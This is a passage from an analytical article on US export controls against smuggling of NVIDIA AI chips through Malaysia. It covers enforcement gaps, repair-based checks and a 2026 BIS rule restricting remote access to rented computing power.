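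Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the rule but has complained that Malaysia lacks the information to enforce it. He told parliament on 1 December that the authorities did not know who was importing the chips and that Malaysia had asked the United States to "give us a list" (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The request is sensible because licence applications and reports under the exception should give BIS much of such a list for new shipments, and Malaysian officials can visit a local warehouse more easily than BIS's few export control officers can. But cooperation has been poor in the past. Teoh reports that Singapore said it received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

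Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts US conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but rejects any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December he called the new restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control.

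BIS can restrict a named company instead of a country, which affects far fewer innocent businesses than a rule for five countries. When it put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in November, Malaysia told data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. But BIS has to identify the company first, and the people behind it can set up another for a few thousand dollars. A licence requirement for the whole country also covers companies that BIS has never heard of.

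### Where chips and coins can be checked

Screening mixed coins makes sense only if they have a controlled exit, usually an exchange. The check is far from perfect, since only a small share of the money stolen from Bybit was frozen, but a thief with traceable coins has to keep finding people willing to take them.

Smuggled chips have no comparable exit. Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal within China, so a Chinese dealer has no legal reason to ask how a server left Malaysia. China controls some imports for its own purposes, as when it restricted the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025. But US investigators can't rely on Chinese customs officers to enforce American rules.

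The last useful checks therefore have to happen before the chips reach China. Malaysia's export permit is one, and the US licence is an earlier one. NVIDIA sometimes checks too. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the $120 million order through the Malaysian front company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA staff. Once the chips have left for China, the smuggler doesn't need to deal with regulators or NVIDIA again.

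NVIDIA could in principle check chips later, when they come in for repair, by comparing their serial numbers with its sales records. But chips fail too seldom for this to matter much. At the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the buyer of 2,400 chips would need about 11 replacements a year, or 54 over five years. The buyer could avoid the check by ordering 54 spares, which at $50,000 each would cost $2.7 million, a little over 2 percent of the original order.

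Failures may be more common in a badly run data centre, but the buyer can go to an independent repairer. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted NVIDIA chips.

Software updates give NVIDIA little more control at present. It offers its ordinary drivers for free download, and one person can download a copy for thousands of chips. An owner can also keep using an old version. NVIDIA could design future chips to stop working unless they regularly proved their location and received renewed permission to run. That would give it strong control over smuggled chips, but it would also amount to the kill switch NVIDIA opposes.

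NVIDIA and BIS have more influence over companies that expect to buy again. Unlike a front company set up for a single order, a data centre that wants the next generation of chips has a good reason to keep its records in order.

### Renting chips without moving them

A company in China doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one in Malaysia, and neither shipment records nor a location check would show anything wrong.

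This was generally legal until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

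A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost about $27 million at the price in the Earthmade transaction.

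Recommendation systems for online shops and social media don't need a licence. BIS will consider other applications case by case, so the rule does not ban all large rentals to Chinese companies.

Chinese customers could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres, for example 700 H100s from each of ten, for a total of 7,000. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to work as a single system, so splitting the rental would not help a customer who needed one large system to train a model. It could help a customer who wanted to run many copies of a finished model, because the copies don't have to work together.

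Investigating remote access means tracing customers instead of chips. The Thai industry source points out that a company could rent a group of chips and pass access to someone in a restricted country. The data centre would then have to find out who owns its customer, who really uses the chips and for what. The rule requires these checks, including on indirect ownership. Malaysian data centres have not had to disclose their users, although Teoh reports that NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information.

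Rented computing power resembles mixed coins more closely than smuggled servers do. An hour on one H100 is as good as an hour on another, and it leaves no object for an inspector to examine later. A cloud company serves honest and restricted customers from the same pool of chips. But like a custodial mixer, it usually has account and payment records that could show who used what. Investigators would need access to those records, which could still mislead them if a reseller gave the cloud company a false name for the real user.

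Honest customers may also make up a smaller share of the business than in the example of the 1,000 shipments. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If so, the remote-access control is meant to restrict much of the business that Malaysian operators fear losing. NVIDIA's own limit allowed its cloud partners to do up to 49 percent of their business with Chinese customers, so a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented about 4,900 of them to those customers, more than six times the new threshold.

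Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements are open to dispute. The threat should still matter to operators that plan to expand, because they will need new chips from the United States, but those that already have all the chips they want have less to lose.
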